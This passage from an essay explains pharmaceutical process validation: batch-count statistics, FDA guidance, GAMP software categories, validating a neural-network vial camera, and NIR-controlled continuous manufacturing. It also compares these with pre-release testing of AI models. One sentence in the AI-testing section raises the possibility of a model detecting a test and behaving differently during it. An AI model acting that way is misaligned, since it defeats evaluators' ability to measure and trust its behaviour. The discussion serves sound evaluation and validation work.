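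Suppose a manufacturer wants this chance to be at least 95%. With no earlier batches, three good runs make *a* equal to 4 and leave *b* at 1, for a chance of only 80%. The manufacturer would need 18 good runs to reach 19/20, or 95%. If it has already made 15 good development batches by essentially the same process, it starts with *a* = 16 and *b* = 1. Three more good runs are then exactly enough, because development supplied the other 15 successes.

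The answer depends heavily on that history. If one of the 15 development batches had failed, the manufacturer would start with *a* = 15 and *b* = 2 and would need 23 good runs. If all 15 had passed but came from smaller equipment, the manufacturer might count each as half a batch and would then need 11. Chemists and engineers have to judge how relevant a small batch is to a large one, because statistics can't determine it. A manufacturer eager to start selling has a reason to overstate that relevance.

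The number of qualification runs needed depends just as much on the target. A 95% chance that the next batch will pass is an average over all the failure rates the process might have. After 15 development batches and three qualification runs, the same calculation leaves a 38% chance that the true failure rate is above 5%. To bring that chance below 5%, the manufacturer would need 58 successes in total, which means 43 qualification batches instead of three.

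Breen and colleagues also give an example without a Bayesian starting point. A team has ten successful clinical batches and wants 90% confidence that at least 90% of batches will pass. Using an approximate formula, they calculate that the team needs 15 successes in total, or five more runs. The exact formula would require 22 successes, or 12 more runs. They acknowledge that the exact method is the only one they list that guarantees the stated confidence, though statisticians have criticised it as wastefully cautious. With so few batches, the choice of formula can greatly change the number of runs required.

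### What FDA put in place of the number

FDA's 2011 guidance sets no fixed number of batches. Manufacturers choose the number themselves but must have a sound reason for it. They should combine data from the laboratory, pilot plant and commercial line, and take enough samples for statistical confidence both within and between batches. FDA strongly recommends statistical measures of whether the process is good enough, where such measures make sense. Manufacturers should continue extra sampling after the product goes on sale, until they know how much testing routine production needs.

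ISPE volunteers tried to turn this into numbers. Bryder, Etling and colleagues, in *Stage 2 Process Validation*, have a team rate how well it understands the product, the process and the controls, and then work out how much risk remains. If the risk is severe, the process isn't ready for qualification. For the other levels, the two ISPE papers suggest these numbers, among others:

| Remaining risk | Experience (Bryder and colleagues) | Tolerance intervals (Breen and colleagues) | Batch success rate (Breen and colleagues) |
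|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1–2 | 4 | 7 |
| Low | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Moderate | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| High | 10 | 24 | 24 |

The counts in the last two columns can include comparable earlier batches, so a higher count doesn't always require more qualification runs. But the largest number in each row is more than twice the smallest, and both teams admit that their confidence levels are somewhat arbitrary. Bryder and colleagues advise manufacturers with high-risk processes to learn more about them before qualification, because extra batches can't replace that understanding.

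Agalloco thought the three-batch convention should stay. His article in Pharmaceutical Technology appeared just after the final guidance but responded to the 2008 draft. He took the draft to imply that manufacturers needed many more batches, and he used 30 as the usual size of a statistically adequate sample. In 20 years at three large firms, he had seen only six products that needed more than 30 batches in a year. For a product made once every 18 months, 30 batches would take 45 years.

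He also argued that the number of qualification runs matters less than it seems. Manufacturers with good development data need fewer runs, automated laboratories can test each batch more thoroughly, and monitoring during production soon provides far more data than qualification did. In his experience, inadequate validation came more from poor science behind the process than from too few batches. He treated three batches as the normal expectation, but was willing to let manufacturers sell a product after a single good batch if they had done enough development work.

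The practical objection is strong, although 30 is only a rule of thumb. Even 30 successes would leave an upper bound of almost 10% on the failure rate. The argument from prior knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Agalloco also wrote that firms had not developed most existing products and processes rigorously. For those products, three batches had little else to support them. He pointed out that three batches had served patients well for more than 20 years, but manufacturers were also testing every batch before release, so we can't tell from that record how much the three runs contributed. Citeline's *U.S. Manufacturers Still Favor Three Batches in Process Validation* reported that the industry was keeping to three despite FDA's prodding.

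### Testing an AI model as a qualification run

A developer who tests a model before release can write a protocol much like the factory's. It would specify the model version, its instructions and tools, the test prompts, the number of answers to each prompt and the passing score. It would also cover the grader, since FDA expects a protocol to state whether the laboratory's test methods have been validated. If an automated grader recognises only half the harmful answers, the true failure rate could be twice the measured rate. A developer who retrains a model to fix the failures found in a test has turned that test into development data, and needs new prompts to find out whether the fix works more generally. For the same reason, a drug maker shouldn't set its specifications from its validation runs.

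Worst-case testing carries over less well. Engineers can list the limits of a filling machine, such as its top speed and the thickest permitted solution, and they usually have physical reasons to expect the middle of the range to be safer than the edges. Prompts have no obvious edges. Developers hire people to attack their models, but an unsuccessful attack shows only that those people didn't find a weakness with the time and methods they had. Developers also can't assume that prompts similar to the tested ones are safe, because Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings can change the risk greatly.

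AI developers can run many more trials than drug manufacturers, because testing a model doesn't use it up and running 3,000 prompts is much cheaper than making 59 batches of a drug. But the 3,000 prompts may amount to fewer independent trials. If they consist of 300 situations, each worded in ten ways, a test with no failures rules out failure rates above a threshold between 0.1% and 1%, depending on how similarly the model treats the different wordings.

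All these prompts also test one model, so they resemble many vials from a single batch. This may be what the developer of a frozen model needs, because the same model will go on answering users. Each retrained version of a periodically updated model is more like a new batch. Suppose the factory retrains its inspection camera every quarter and the first three versions pass. This rules out only a failure rate above 63% among future versions. Collecting 59 successes would take almost 15 years, and by then the training method would surely have changed. The factory therefore can't validate its retraining procedure from a handful of good versions and then stop testing, but it can give every new version the full test.

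Experience with earlier versions could reduce the testing a new version needs, as development batches do for a drug. Breen and colleagues suggest that Bayesian estimates based on past data may be most useful after minor modifications to an existing process. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a modification to a neural network is minor, because a small amount of retraining can remove an ability the last version had. A cautious developer would give old results much less weight than new ones, at least until it had measured how well one version's results predicted the next's.

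When so little is known about the process, a passed test supports little more than the sampling calculation, and only for prompts like those in the test. Recording probabilities instead of passes and failures can provide more information from the same prompts, as tolerance intervals do for batches. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures work this way, although the method did poorly on real users' prompts. FDA's preference for qualification under normal conditions is also hard to follow if a model can detect a test and behave differently during it.

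FDA's exception for drugs made in very small numbers may therefore be a better precedent for AI than the three-batch convention. A developer could release a new version to a small group of users, check a larger share of its answers than usual, and keep the previous version ready to restore. The precedent works only if someone can spot failures quickly. A drug maker can test each batch against a specification before selling it, but many harmful answers from an AI model would be discovered only after a user had acted on them.

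## Validating computers and sorting software into GAMP categories

By the early 1980s small computers were running autoclaves, tracking ingredients and printing labels in drug factories. Software doesn't wear out as a pump does, but a mistake in a program recurs whenever the same conditions do, so one wrong formula can spoil every load. People can read software, though, and drug makers came to validate it by writing down what a program must do, checking that the code does it, and testing the result. This works well for an autoclave controller but much less well for the neural network in the vial factory's camera, because nobody can find the rule for spotting a crack by reading the network's code.

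### Hardware as equipment, software as records

FDA's *Computerized Systems in Drug Establishments* (1983), the "Blue Book", gave inspectors detailed instructions to find out which steps a computer controlled and follow each control loop from end to end. In a steam autoclave, sensors send temperatures and pressures to a microprocessor, which opens and closes the steam and vacuum valves. Any part of this loop can fail. A faulty signal converter, for instance, could cause the screen to display a sensor reading of 80°C as 100°C.

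The 1978 regulations contained only a few lines about computers, so FDA applied its existing rules to them. It treated hardware as equipment, which a factory must locate sensibly, maintain and calibrate, and software as records or written procedures, which a factory must approve, protect and keep. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability To Hardware and Software* (1984) made this division formal policy for application software, meaning programs written for a particular task.

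In April 1987, FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Source Code for Process Control Application Programs* treated source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, as part of the master production record. That record holds the approved instructions for making a product, and when a program controls the process, some of those instructions exist only in its source code. The manufacturer therefore had to review and approve the code before using it, as it would a paper recipe. Reviewers were to check that the program had the right formulas, sequence of steps and decision criteria, and to remove dead code left over from earlier versions. They could use flow diagrams to help, but FDA didn't accept diagrams in place of the code.

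Computer testing resembled process validation. FDA wanted worst-case conditions, at least three runs, a written protocol and revalidation after significant changes. It considered a one-hour test insufficient for a computer that would run continuously for 14 days. It also described a program that could record only two lots of an ingredient. If a batch used three, the program might record the second and third as a single lot, and the factory would lose track of which material went where.

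In another of FDA's examples, an operator correctly changes the directions on a drug label but accidentally erases "100 ml" and retypes it as "150 ml". The proofreaders miss the error because their procedure is to check only the part that was supposed to change.

Purchased software was harder to check because suppliers kept some of their code secret. FDA acknowledged that manufacturers had to accept such code "on faith", and it told inspectors to ask what the manufacturer had done about these "program blind spots". A supplier's certificate wasn't enough, and the manufacturer remained responsible even if the supplier had done most of the testing.

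### Following one requirement through the V-model

Software engineers already tested software in sequence, from single pieces of code up to whole systems. In the late 1980s drug makers added the installation, operational and performance qualification that they used for equipment, partly because FDA was familiar with it, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Perspective on Computer Validation* (2007). From the mid-1990s they usually drew the work as a V. The left arm runs down from general requirements to detailed design, developers build the system at the bottom, and the right arm runs up through the tests. Each specification on the left has a matching test on the right.

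Suppose a factory buys an autoclave for bottles of infusion fluid and requires that the controller start cooling only after the coldest bottle has received an F₀ of 9, the equivalent of nine minutes at 121°C. The table follows this requirement through the V, using the pairs of specifications and tests in PIC/S's *Good Practices for Computerised Systems in Regulated "GXP" Environments* (2007).

| Specification | Content for this requirement | Matching test |
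|---|---|---|
| User requirements | Cooling must not start until the coldest bottle has an F₀ of at least 9 | Performance qualification: full loads, with independent probes and bottles of spores in the coldest places |
| Functional specification | Every second, the controller takes the lowest probe reading, adds the equivalent time to a running total, and keeps the steam on until the total reaches 9 | Operational qualification: simulated probe signals, including one cold probe and one disconnected probe |
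| Design specification | Probe types, wiring, software version, and the amount to add each second, 10^((*T* − 121)/10)/60 minutes | Installation qualification: the right probes on the right inputs, calibrated, with the right software version |

The testers can calculate the correct result beforehand. At a steady 118°C, each minute counts as 10^(−0.3), or about half a minute, so the steam should stay on for about 18 minutes. At 124°C, it should stay on for about four and a half minutes.

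Suppose a programmer mistakenly used the average of ten probes instead of the lowest. If every simulated probe reads 118°C, the controller still passes the test. But if nine probes read 121°C and one reads 111°C, the average is 120°C, and the controller starts cooling after about 11.3 minutes. By then the coldest bottle has an F₀ of only 1.1. The test with one cold probe would reveal the mistake, and a colleague who read the code would also find it.

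Engineers track all this in a traceability matrix, a table with a row for each requirement. Each row lists the parts of the specifications that implement the requirement, the tests that check it, and the results. An empty cell means nobody has designed or tested something the factory needs. If the factory later switches to another kind of probe, engineers can look up which tests to repeat.

The controller needs only a few temperature tests because its code contains one formula and one comparison. A reviewer can read the code and see that nothing unusual happens at, say, 119.3°C. This gives engineers a reason to extend the test results to all the temperatures between those tested, much as the killing law lets them extend measurements of spores.

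This reason weakens as programs grow. PIC/S accepts that functional tests may be adequate for simple controllers, but warns that for critical or complex systems they give only limited assurance about hidden functions and code. If a buyer can't fully assess a program, PIC/S considers it even more important to know that the developer followed a good, documented process in building it. So the buyer audits the supplier, reads its error reports and asks other customers about their experience. British government committees called software that was hard to scrutinize in this way "software of uncertain pedigree".

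The V-model also depends on having the right requirements. PIC/S wants them to be consistent with each other and specific enough to verify objectively. Pharmaceutical Technology's history, written by practitioners, reports that user requirements came out of their informal poll as the main difficulty in validating computers. One reason is that people do useful things nobody has asked them to do. In an example from FDA's 1983 guide, two workers add a coarse white granular ingredient to a batch. If someone has brought a fine white powder by mistake, they will probably notice. A computer that checks only the weight and the transfer won't, even if it meets every written requirement.

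### How GAMP began

FDA also inspects foreign factories that supply the American market. Its inspections in the late 1980s and early 1990s alarmed British drug makers, and in 1991 David Selby of Glaxo and a few colleagues at other firms formed a group to work out what regulators expected of computers. Wyn (2021) recounts in *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!* that a British government inspector, Tony Trill, suggested the name GAMP, for Good Automated Manufacturing Practice.

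The group wrote first for suppliers, because drug makers were buying automated equipment from firms that might know little about GMP. Members received the *Supplier Guide* in 1994, and the group published it a year later. New editions followed in 1996 and 1998, and the 1998 edition included a guide for users. The group joined ISPE in 2000.

GAMP 4 came out in December 2001 and extended the advice from manufacturing to other regulated areas, such as laboratories and clinical trials. *Celebrating 25 Years of GAMP® Americas* (Stockton, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wakeham, 2025) says that GAMP then became a name rather than an acronym. GAMP 5 (2008) put more emphasis on risk and on understanding the process. Its second edition (2022) added material on cloud services, on software that developers build in short cycles, and on machine learning.

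GAMP guides are industry advice and have no legal force of their own, but FDA recommended GAMP 4 in 2003 and the British regulator recommended GAMP 5 in 2015.

### The software categories

The early guides already matched the amount of validation to the type of software. A program that many customers had used and that a buyer couldn't alter needed less validation than one written for a single factory. GAMP 4 had five categories. The table uses the GAMP 5 names, except for firmware. It combines the GAMP 4 summary in PIC/S's guide with later descriptions by ISPE members and the consultant R.D. McDowall.

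| Category | Example | Typical validation work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure software | Operating system, database, backup tool | Record the version and check the installation; tests of the applications also exercise it indirectly |
| 2. Firmware (GAMP 4 only) | Built-in program of a laboratory balance | Record the version, calibrate the instrument, check it against user requirements |
| 3. Non-configured product | Instrument software used with its default settings | Record the version, test against user requirements, consider auditing the supplier if the use is critical or complex |
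| 4. Configured product | Laboratory database set up to follow the factory's own approval steps | As for category 3, but also record and test the configuration, and normally audit the supplier if the use is critical or complex |
| 5. Custom application | Macro that one laboratory wrote to calculate potency | Write specifications, review the code, test the parts and the whole system, audit any outside developer |

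GAMP 5 dropped category 2, firmware, but kept the other numbers, so its list runs 1, 3, 4, 5. Firmware is software that the manufacturer builds into a device, originally on a chip that users couldn't change. By 2008 some instruments let users store their own routines, so the term "firmware" described where a program was stored but was no longer much help in judging its risk. The GAMP group decided to classify each program by its nature instead.

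McDowall (2009), in *Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories*, advised laboratories to ignore this change because a chemist who calibrates a balance and checks its readings has already tested the fixed program inside it, so separate software validation would add work for little benefit. He also noted that GAMP 5 now conflicted with the *United States Pharmacopeia*, which treated such instruments as equipment to qualify. McDowall and four co-authors later worked out a compromise in *Harmonizing USP &lt;1058&gt; and GAMP for Analytical Instrument Qualification* (Vuolo-Schuessler, Newton and colleagues, 2014). They let the ordinary instrument test cover simple firmware, added a check of any built-in calculations, and asked users to specify, review and test the routines they wrote themselves.

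The boundaries between categories 3, 4 and 5 were also hard to draw. McDowall had validated a program that was category 3 on one type of mass spectrometer, where the laboratory used it as installed, and category 4 on another, where the laboratory had set up electronic signatures. He defined configuration as using the supplier's own tools, such as menus and switches, to change what a product does, and customization as writing code, including code in a scripting language inside the product. Suppliers' marketing departments liked to call both of them configuration, because buyers knew that custom code meant more validation.

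GAMP 5 treated categories 3 to 5 as a continuum. Wyn and Clark (2023) add in *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* that most systems combine components from several categories, and that the category is only one factor in deciding how much work to do. Other factors include the effect on patients and products and the system's complexity and novelty.

Many firms had still used the categories as a checklist. Ashworth (2026), in *When Is a Category Not a Category?*, explains that the categories can reasonably measure how likely a component is to still contain defects when it goes into use, but not how much harm a defect would do. Even as a measure of likelihood they are rough, since a very complex configuration may be more likely to contain a defect than very simple custom code. Ashworth would check a configured component more if it is unusually complex, new to the market or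 from a weak supplier, and less if it is an exact copy of a proven configuration.

### Electronic records and the growth of paperwork

In 1991 drug makers asked FDA whether an electronic signature could replace the full handwritten one that its rules required on master production records. Six years later FDA issued a much broader rule, part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covered text, data, pictures and sound in digital form. Firms had to limit access to their systems, validate them, and keep an audit trail, a computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted a record.

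Firms had trouble working out which systems Part 11 covered. Many computers produced a record that someone then printed and signed, and it was unclear whether the paper or the file counted as official. Some firms applied the rule to nearly everything. By 2003, as ISPE recounts, FDA had concluded that broad readings of Part 11 were raising costs more than it had foreseen and discouraging new technology without benefiting public health. It narrowed its definition of the records the rule covered. It also promised "enforcement discretion" over validation, audit trails, keeping and copying records, and systems older than the rule. Part 11 stayed in force, and firms still had to meet the ordinary GMP rules on records.

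Part 11 wasn't the only source of paperwork. Pharmaceutical Technology's contributors recalled that in the 1990s a consultant advised one firm to file a formal change request before replacing a printer's toner cartridge. McDowall complained that laboratories buying standard commercial software had written functional and design specifications for it "for virtually no gain" and at great cost. The supplier had already designed the product, so the laboratories were describing decisions they hadn't made and couldn't change. He blamed this on the use of a V-model for everything when it was meant for process equipment, and he welcomed GAMP 5's different life cycles for different categories.

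### Computer Software Assurance

The part of FDA that regulates medical devices responded to this complaint with draft guidance in 2022 and a final version in September 2025. On 3 February 2026, it replaced that version with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). A new device regulation based on an international quality standard had taken effect the day before, and the current version refers to that standard.

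The guidance covers software that firms use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, but not software for drug manufacturing. FDA's device and biologics centres wrote it and only consulted the drug centre. Drug makers can use its approach if they satisfy their own regulations. Many will encounter it through GAMP, because the second edition of GAMP 5 adopted the main ideas from the device centre's programme before the guidance was final.

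FDA asks a manufacturer to identify the purpose of each software function and consider what would happen if it failed. A function has a "high process risk" if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that makes the product unsafe. For example, FDA doesn't rate the risk as high for a program that orders materials and sends them to the production line if a qualified person checks them before use, but it does if the program also replaces that check.

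The manufacturer then matches the testing to the risk. For a high-risk function, this may mean scripted tests, with written steps and expected results. For other functions, experienced staff can explore the software and try to break it without a script. They can use the software's logs as evidence instead of printing screenshots. If the supplier has tested the product well, the manufacturer can start from that work and add only the tests its own use requires.

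FDA includes a sample record, less than a page long, for a spreadsheet that plots defect data. A tester creates, reads, updates and deletes an analysis, and finds that typing text into a number field produces an error. The firm adds a rule that accepts only numbers, repeats the test and declares the spreadsheet fit for use.

This approach improves on sorting by category because the effort depends on what a failure would do to the product. But the manufacturer must still decide what counts as enough evidence when the risk is high. FDA says the approach can apply to machine learning tools used in production, but gives no worked example.

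### Sorting the parts of the inspection camera

Suppose the vial factory buys its camera from a supplier that provides a base model, a neural network already trained on millions of pictures of glass containers. The factory's engineers use the supplier's tool to train this model further on photographs of their own vials. The training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the engineers then freeze them.

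The operating system and the runtime, which runs the network on the camera's computer, would fall into category 1. So would the framework, the library of standard operations developers use to build neural networks. Thousands of others use this software and would probably notice a serious bug. But a new version may round numbers slightly differently and change the verdict on a borderline vial, so the factory should run its test photographs again after an upgrade.

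The settings fall into category 4. They include the vial size and the rejection threshold, which is the score above which the camera discards a vial. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes only one number but could let many more cracked vials pass. Changing an autoclave's temperature setting could also have a large effect, but engineers can calculate that effect beforehand. For the camera, they have to measure the effect on test photographs.

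The base model looks like a category 3 product if the supplier has sold it to hundreds of factories. Ashworth gives past use as a reason to expect fewer defects, provided the situations were similar. Years of inspecting soft-drink bottles are little evidence that a model can detect hairline cracks in small vials, and the factory's further training has also changed the model.

The trained weights are the hardest part to categorize. The engineers wrote no code and used only the supplier's tool, which fits McDowall's definition of configuration and suggests category 4. But the weights are unique to this factory, so nobody else has any experience with them. Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues explain that GAMP treats custom software as high-risk for the same reason. Category 5 is therefore the safer choice, although it usually involves a code review and the weights contain no code to review.

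The categories rank software by what people had to do to create it. This is a sensible guide for ordinary programs, because someone who writes 1,000 lines of code has more chances to make a mistake than someone who ticks a box. But retraining a network may take one click and change every weight. Versions 7 and 8 of the camera's model could have the same code, settings and category, yet version 8 could miss twice as many cracks. FDA's proofreaders missed the wrong volume on the label because they read only the part that was meant to change, but after retraining a network, engineers can't point to any part that was meant to stay the same.

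GAMP's second edition doesn't seem to ask anyone to rely on categories alone, and learned weights probably belong at the far end of its continuum. But then the categories don't help to tell one learned model from another. A network tested on 50 cracked vials would sit at the same point as one tested on 50,000. FDA's test for medical devices is more useful here because it generally rates software as high-risk if the software determines whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review, whatever its category.

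Record-keeping carries over better. The factory can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file and log who installed the file and when, so an inspector can confirm that the approved version is in use. If the model learned continuously, the log would fill with changes that no person had approved.

### Why a learned function leaves gaps in the matrix

Suppose the factory requires its camera to reject at least 99% of vials with a crack longer than half a millimetre. The top row of the V still applies, because engineers can test this requirement by running cracked vials past the camera. If the camera missed none of 299 randomly chosen vials with such cracks, the zero-failure calculation would support the claim with 95% confidence. This evidence is weaker than the autoclave's because it concerns an average over vials like those tested.

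The two kinds of software differ in the lower rows. Hand-written inspection software might look for thin dark lines, measure their length and reject the vial if a line is longer than 0.5 millimetres. Each step corresponds to a specific piece of code. A tester can try cracks of 0.49 and 0.51 millimetres, and a reviewer can confirm that the program treats every line over 0.5 millimetres the same way.

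In the neural network, the code multiplies each pixel's brightness by weights, adds the results, and repeats this through many layers. The same lines of code handle cracks, stoppers and particles. The figure of 0.5 millimetres appears nowhere, and a single weight may affect the detection of several defects. Engineers therefore cannot enter in the matrix where the system implements the crack requirement. They could follow FDA's 1987 policy and review every line of source code without learning anything about what the system classifies as a crack. A system that detects cracks of 0.51 and 0.60 millimetres may still miss one of 0.55 if a reflection falls across the glass.

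The nearest substitute is the training data. The factory can specify how many cracked vials to photograph, of what sizes and under what lighting, and who must label them. It can also link the requirement to the photographs used to train the network on cracks and to a separate set used to test it. This is worth doing because missing or mislabelled examples are a likely cause of failure. But a specification for the data describes the examples given to the network, and what the network learned from them may be different. If the engineers made their cracked samples by tapping vials with a tool that also left a small scratch, the network may have learned to detect the scratch instead of the crack.

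The 2025 GAMP guide on AI also gives data a central place. ISPE (2025) published this 290-page companion to GAMP 5 for standard, configurable and custom products alike. Its three leaders, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025), in *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, recall that colleagues had been asking how, if at all, they could validate AI. The guide's main proposals, by their account, are these:

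- Firms should establish that their data are fit for the model's particular purpose, since they often collected them for some other reason.
- They should keep records that let others trace the decisions made while developing and using a model.
- Tests should combine measures of performance with checks of robustness and fairness, and people should judge whether the system is usable.
- Once the system is in use, firms should monitor it with live data and have plans for typical incidents.
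- Suppliers and customers should agree on who is responsible for what, and security work should cover attacks on the data and the model.

These proposals replace the missing middle of the V with evidence about how a firm built its model. PIC/S had recommended the same kind of evidence for complex software that buyers couldn't fully inspect. It is less reassuring for a neural network, because even careful developers can't review what a network has learned the way they review ordinary code, and have to rely on tests. A second article, *New GAMP® Guide Provides Framework to Achieve High-Quality AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, by Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, describes the aim as setting out the overall "what" of developing and using AI. A factory would still have to decide how many cracked vials are enough, but it would know that it was looking for cracks, whereas the developer of a general-purpose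 model usually can't specify what to look for that precisely.

The guide also gives advice, from first concept to routine operation, on "dynamic" systems, which keep learning during use. The European Union's draft Annex 22 is stricter and would bar such models from critical manufacturing uses. Both the V-model and the categories assume that engineers finish a version, test it and then release it, so neither fits a camera that learns continuously.

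## Processes that adjust themselves under fixed rules

Drug factories run equipment that changes its own settings during production without anyone approving each change. Regulators accept this when the manufacturer has fixed the rule for making changes and limited how far the settings can move, and can measure the result. The same reasoning applies to some AI systems, though probably to few that learn from their users.

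### From fixed settings to fixed results

FDA's *PAT* (2004), the guidance that introduced process analytical technology, observed that most drug processes ended after a set time, such as ten minutes of blending. Suppose one delivery of powder is finer than the last. Both can pass the official tests, which mostly cover chemical identity and purity, but the finer powder might need 14 minutes to mix instead of 8. A factory that always blends for ten minutes would undermix the finer powder and make less uniform tablets. FDA's alternative was to measure the blend and stop when it is uniform, so that every batch reaches the same uniformity even though blending times differ.

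FDA acknowledged that manufacturers saw its regulatory system as an obstacle to new methods. Many procedures were "treated as being frozen", and many changes required a submission to the agency. Process analytical technology (PAT) was voluntary, and FDA hoped it would reassure firms that new methods wouldn't get stuck in the regulatory process.

FDA still wanted manufacturers to work out a range of acceptable blending times and decide what to do about a batch that fell well outside it. If batches usually take 8 to 14 minutes and one takes 40, something may be wrong with the powder. Long blending can also damage the product, for example by smearing lubricant over the particles so that the tablets dissolve too slowly.

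ICH's development guideline, Q8, gave such ranges a regulatory use. It defines a design space as the combinations of material properties and process settings that the manufacturer has shown to give good product. Once a regulator approves the design space, moving within it doesn't count as a change, but leaving it normally requires a new approval. The design space is defined by combinations because settings interact. A fast blender might suit a high flow of powder but overwork a low one, so separate ranges for speed and flow would allow some bad combinations. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Office of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Assessment (OPMA)*, manufacturers can establish a design space from designed experiments, PAT measurements or prior knowledge.

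Measurements made during production can also replace some testing of the finished product, a practice FDA calls real time release. Since 1985, the United States has allowed makers of heat-sterilized drugs to release a load based on the record of its sterilization cycle. Real time release builds on this by adding measurements of the material itself. Suppose a sensor measures the drug concentration in a blend at 101% of its target, and a tablet made from that blend weighs 98% of its target. The manufacturer can then calculate, without dissolving the tablet, that it contains about 99% of the labelled dose (1.01 × 0.98). The manufacturer needs FDA's approval before it releases an already approved product this way.

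### A loop that controls drug content

Continuous manufacturing combines these ideas. Material flows through connected machines instead of waiting between steps. ICH's members agreed on a guideline for this method in November 2022, and the European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023).

Suppose a continuous line makes tablets from a drug powder and a filler. Two feeders drop the powders into a blender, and the blend flows to a tablet press. Each feeder stands on a scale, measures how fast it is losing weight, and turns its screw faster or slower to hold the flow at the set rate. This feedback loop can't correct an error in its own scale. If a hose rests against the scale under the drug feeder, the feeder might deliver 5% less than the set rate.

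A near-infrared (NIR) sensor at the press can detect the shortfall. It shines light on the powder and measures how much the powder absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. A calibration model converts these absorbances, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, into an estimate of drug content:

estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *bₙxₙ*

Chemists choose the coefficients by measuring many samples with both the sensor and a slower laboratory method. They usually use partial least squares, a form of regression that first condenses the wavelength readings, most of which rise and fall together, into a few summary numbers called scores.

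The controller then applies one rule:

new setting = old setting + *K* × (100 − reading)

The setting is a percentage of the normal feed rate, and the reading is a percentage of the target drug content. The gain, *K*, determines how strongly the controller reacts and is 0.5 here. The software keeps the setting between 85 and 115. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the powder takes three and a half minutes to travel from the feeder to the sensor without spreading out, and that the controller acts every four minutes.

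When the hose touches the scale, the drug content falls to 95. The controller raises the setting by half the error, to 102.5, and the content rises to 97.5. The next correction brings the content to 98.75, and each further one halves the remaining error. The setting ends near 105 and the content near 100. The controller works without information about the hose and would make the same corrections for a worn screw. If the feeder delivered 20 points too little, the setting would stop at its limit of 115 and the content would stay at 95, which should set off an alarm.

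Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *K*. A gain of 1 would remove the whole error in one step, and a gain above 2 would make it grow. The error could also grow if the controller applied the same rule every minute. It would keep correcting an error that it had already corrected, because the better powder would not yet have reached the sensor. The drug content would go from 5 points too low to about 6 too high and then 7.5 too low, with larger swings to follow. The manufacturer therefore has to test the equation on the actual equipment, with its delays.

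The sensor's readings also contain errors. Chemists summarize them with the root mean square error of prediction, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's estimates and laboratory results for samples that they didn't use to fit it. If this is 1 point and the errors are purely random, the controller's responses to them cause real variation in the tablets, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points at a gain of 0.5 and 1 point at a gain of 1. Averaging several readings before each correction reduces this variation.

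Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, or bias, and the usual summary of prediction error can hide it. A prediction error of 1 point could combine 0.8 points of random error with 0.6 points of bias (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The table compares the faulty feeder with a feeder that works perfectly but whose sensor reads 2 points too high.

| Minutes | Faulty feeder, accurate sensor: setting | Faulty feeder, accurate sensor: reading and true content | Good feeder, biased sensor: setting | Good feeder, biased sensor: reading | Good feeder, biased sensor: true content |
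|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| 4 | 102.5 | 97.5 | 99 | 101 | 99 |
| 8 | 103.75 | 98.75 | 98.5 | 100.5 | 98.5 |
| 12 | 104.4 | 99.4 | 98.25 | 100.25 | 98.25 |
| Eventually | 105 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

With the biased sensor, the controller makes a correct product 2 points too weak, while the display settles at exactly 100. No alarm based on that reading can reveal the problem. The factory needs an independent measurement, such as a laboratory test of some tablets. The feeder's setting is also a clue, since a controller that always holds it at 98 is compensating for something.

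Biases of this size occur in practice. Medendorp, Shapally and colleagues (2020), in *Process Control of Drug Product Continuous Manufacturing Operations*, report one batch of a two-drug tablet made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals. For one of the drugs, the NIR average was 100.3% of the labelled amount and the laboratory average was 99.1%. The two averages came from different tablets, which may explain part of the gap. But across ten batches, NIR differed by an average of 1.3% from a calculation based on weights, whereas for the other drug the average difference was almost zero. NIR didn't control the feeders on this line, but if it had, a 1.2-point bias would have shifted the drug content by the same amount.

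### Checking that the sensor's input is familiar

A calibration model gives an estimate for any spectrum, even one from a powder unlike any the chemists measured. Medendorp and colleagues describe how a coarser or finer powder from a supplier might alter the spectrum and change the estimated drug content when the actual content is the same. Their calibration included 8 lots of one drug, 11 of the other, several lots of each inactive ingredient and three instruments. Some of this variety made the estimates less accurate, so a model that tolerates more kinds of powder may be slightly less accurate on the usual kind.

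Two statistics help detect unfamiliar spectra. Hotelling's T² measures how far a spectrum's scores are from the average of the calibration samples, relative to how much those samples varied. If *t* is a score and *s* its standard deviation in the calibration set, T² is the sum of *t*²/*s*² over all the scores. The residual statistic, often called Q, measures the part of the spectrum that the scores leave out. The software reconstructs the spectrum from its scores, subtracts the result from the measured spectrum, and adds up the squares of what remains.

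A sensor that measures only two wavelengths shows why T² and Q are both useful. Suppose that in every calibration sample the two absorbances rose or fell together by almost equal amounts, with a standard deviation of 1 unit each. One score, along the line where they are equal, then describes nearly all the variation. A new powder that is 3 units above average at both wavelengths fits this pattern but lies far out along the line. Its T² is 9, above the limit of about 6.6 that only 1% of samples like the calibration ones would exceed. Another powder is 1 unit above average at one wavelength and 1 unit below at the other. Its score is zero, so its T² is also zero and it looks typical by that measure. But the reconstruction leaves out both deviations, which makes Q equal to 2 (1² + 1²), far more than for the calibration samples. This powder might contain an ingredient that was absent from those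 samples.

A spectrum can pass both checks and still give a wrong estimate. If coarse particles change the spectrum the same way a small drop in drug content does, it looks like the spectrum of a familiar sample with slightly less drug. If the laboratory's reference results were all 2% too high, every familiar spectrum will give an estimate 2% too high. Vertex therefore also compared its NIR results with those from the laboratory method every year and after certain events.

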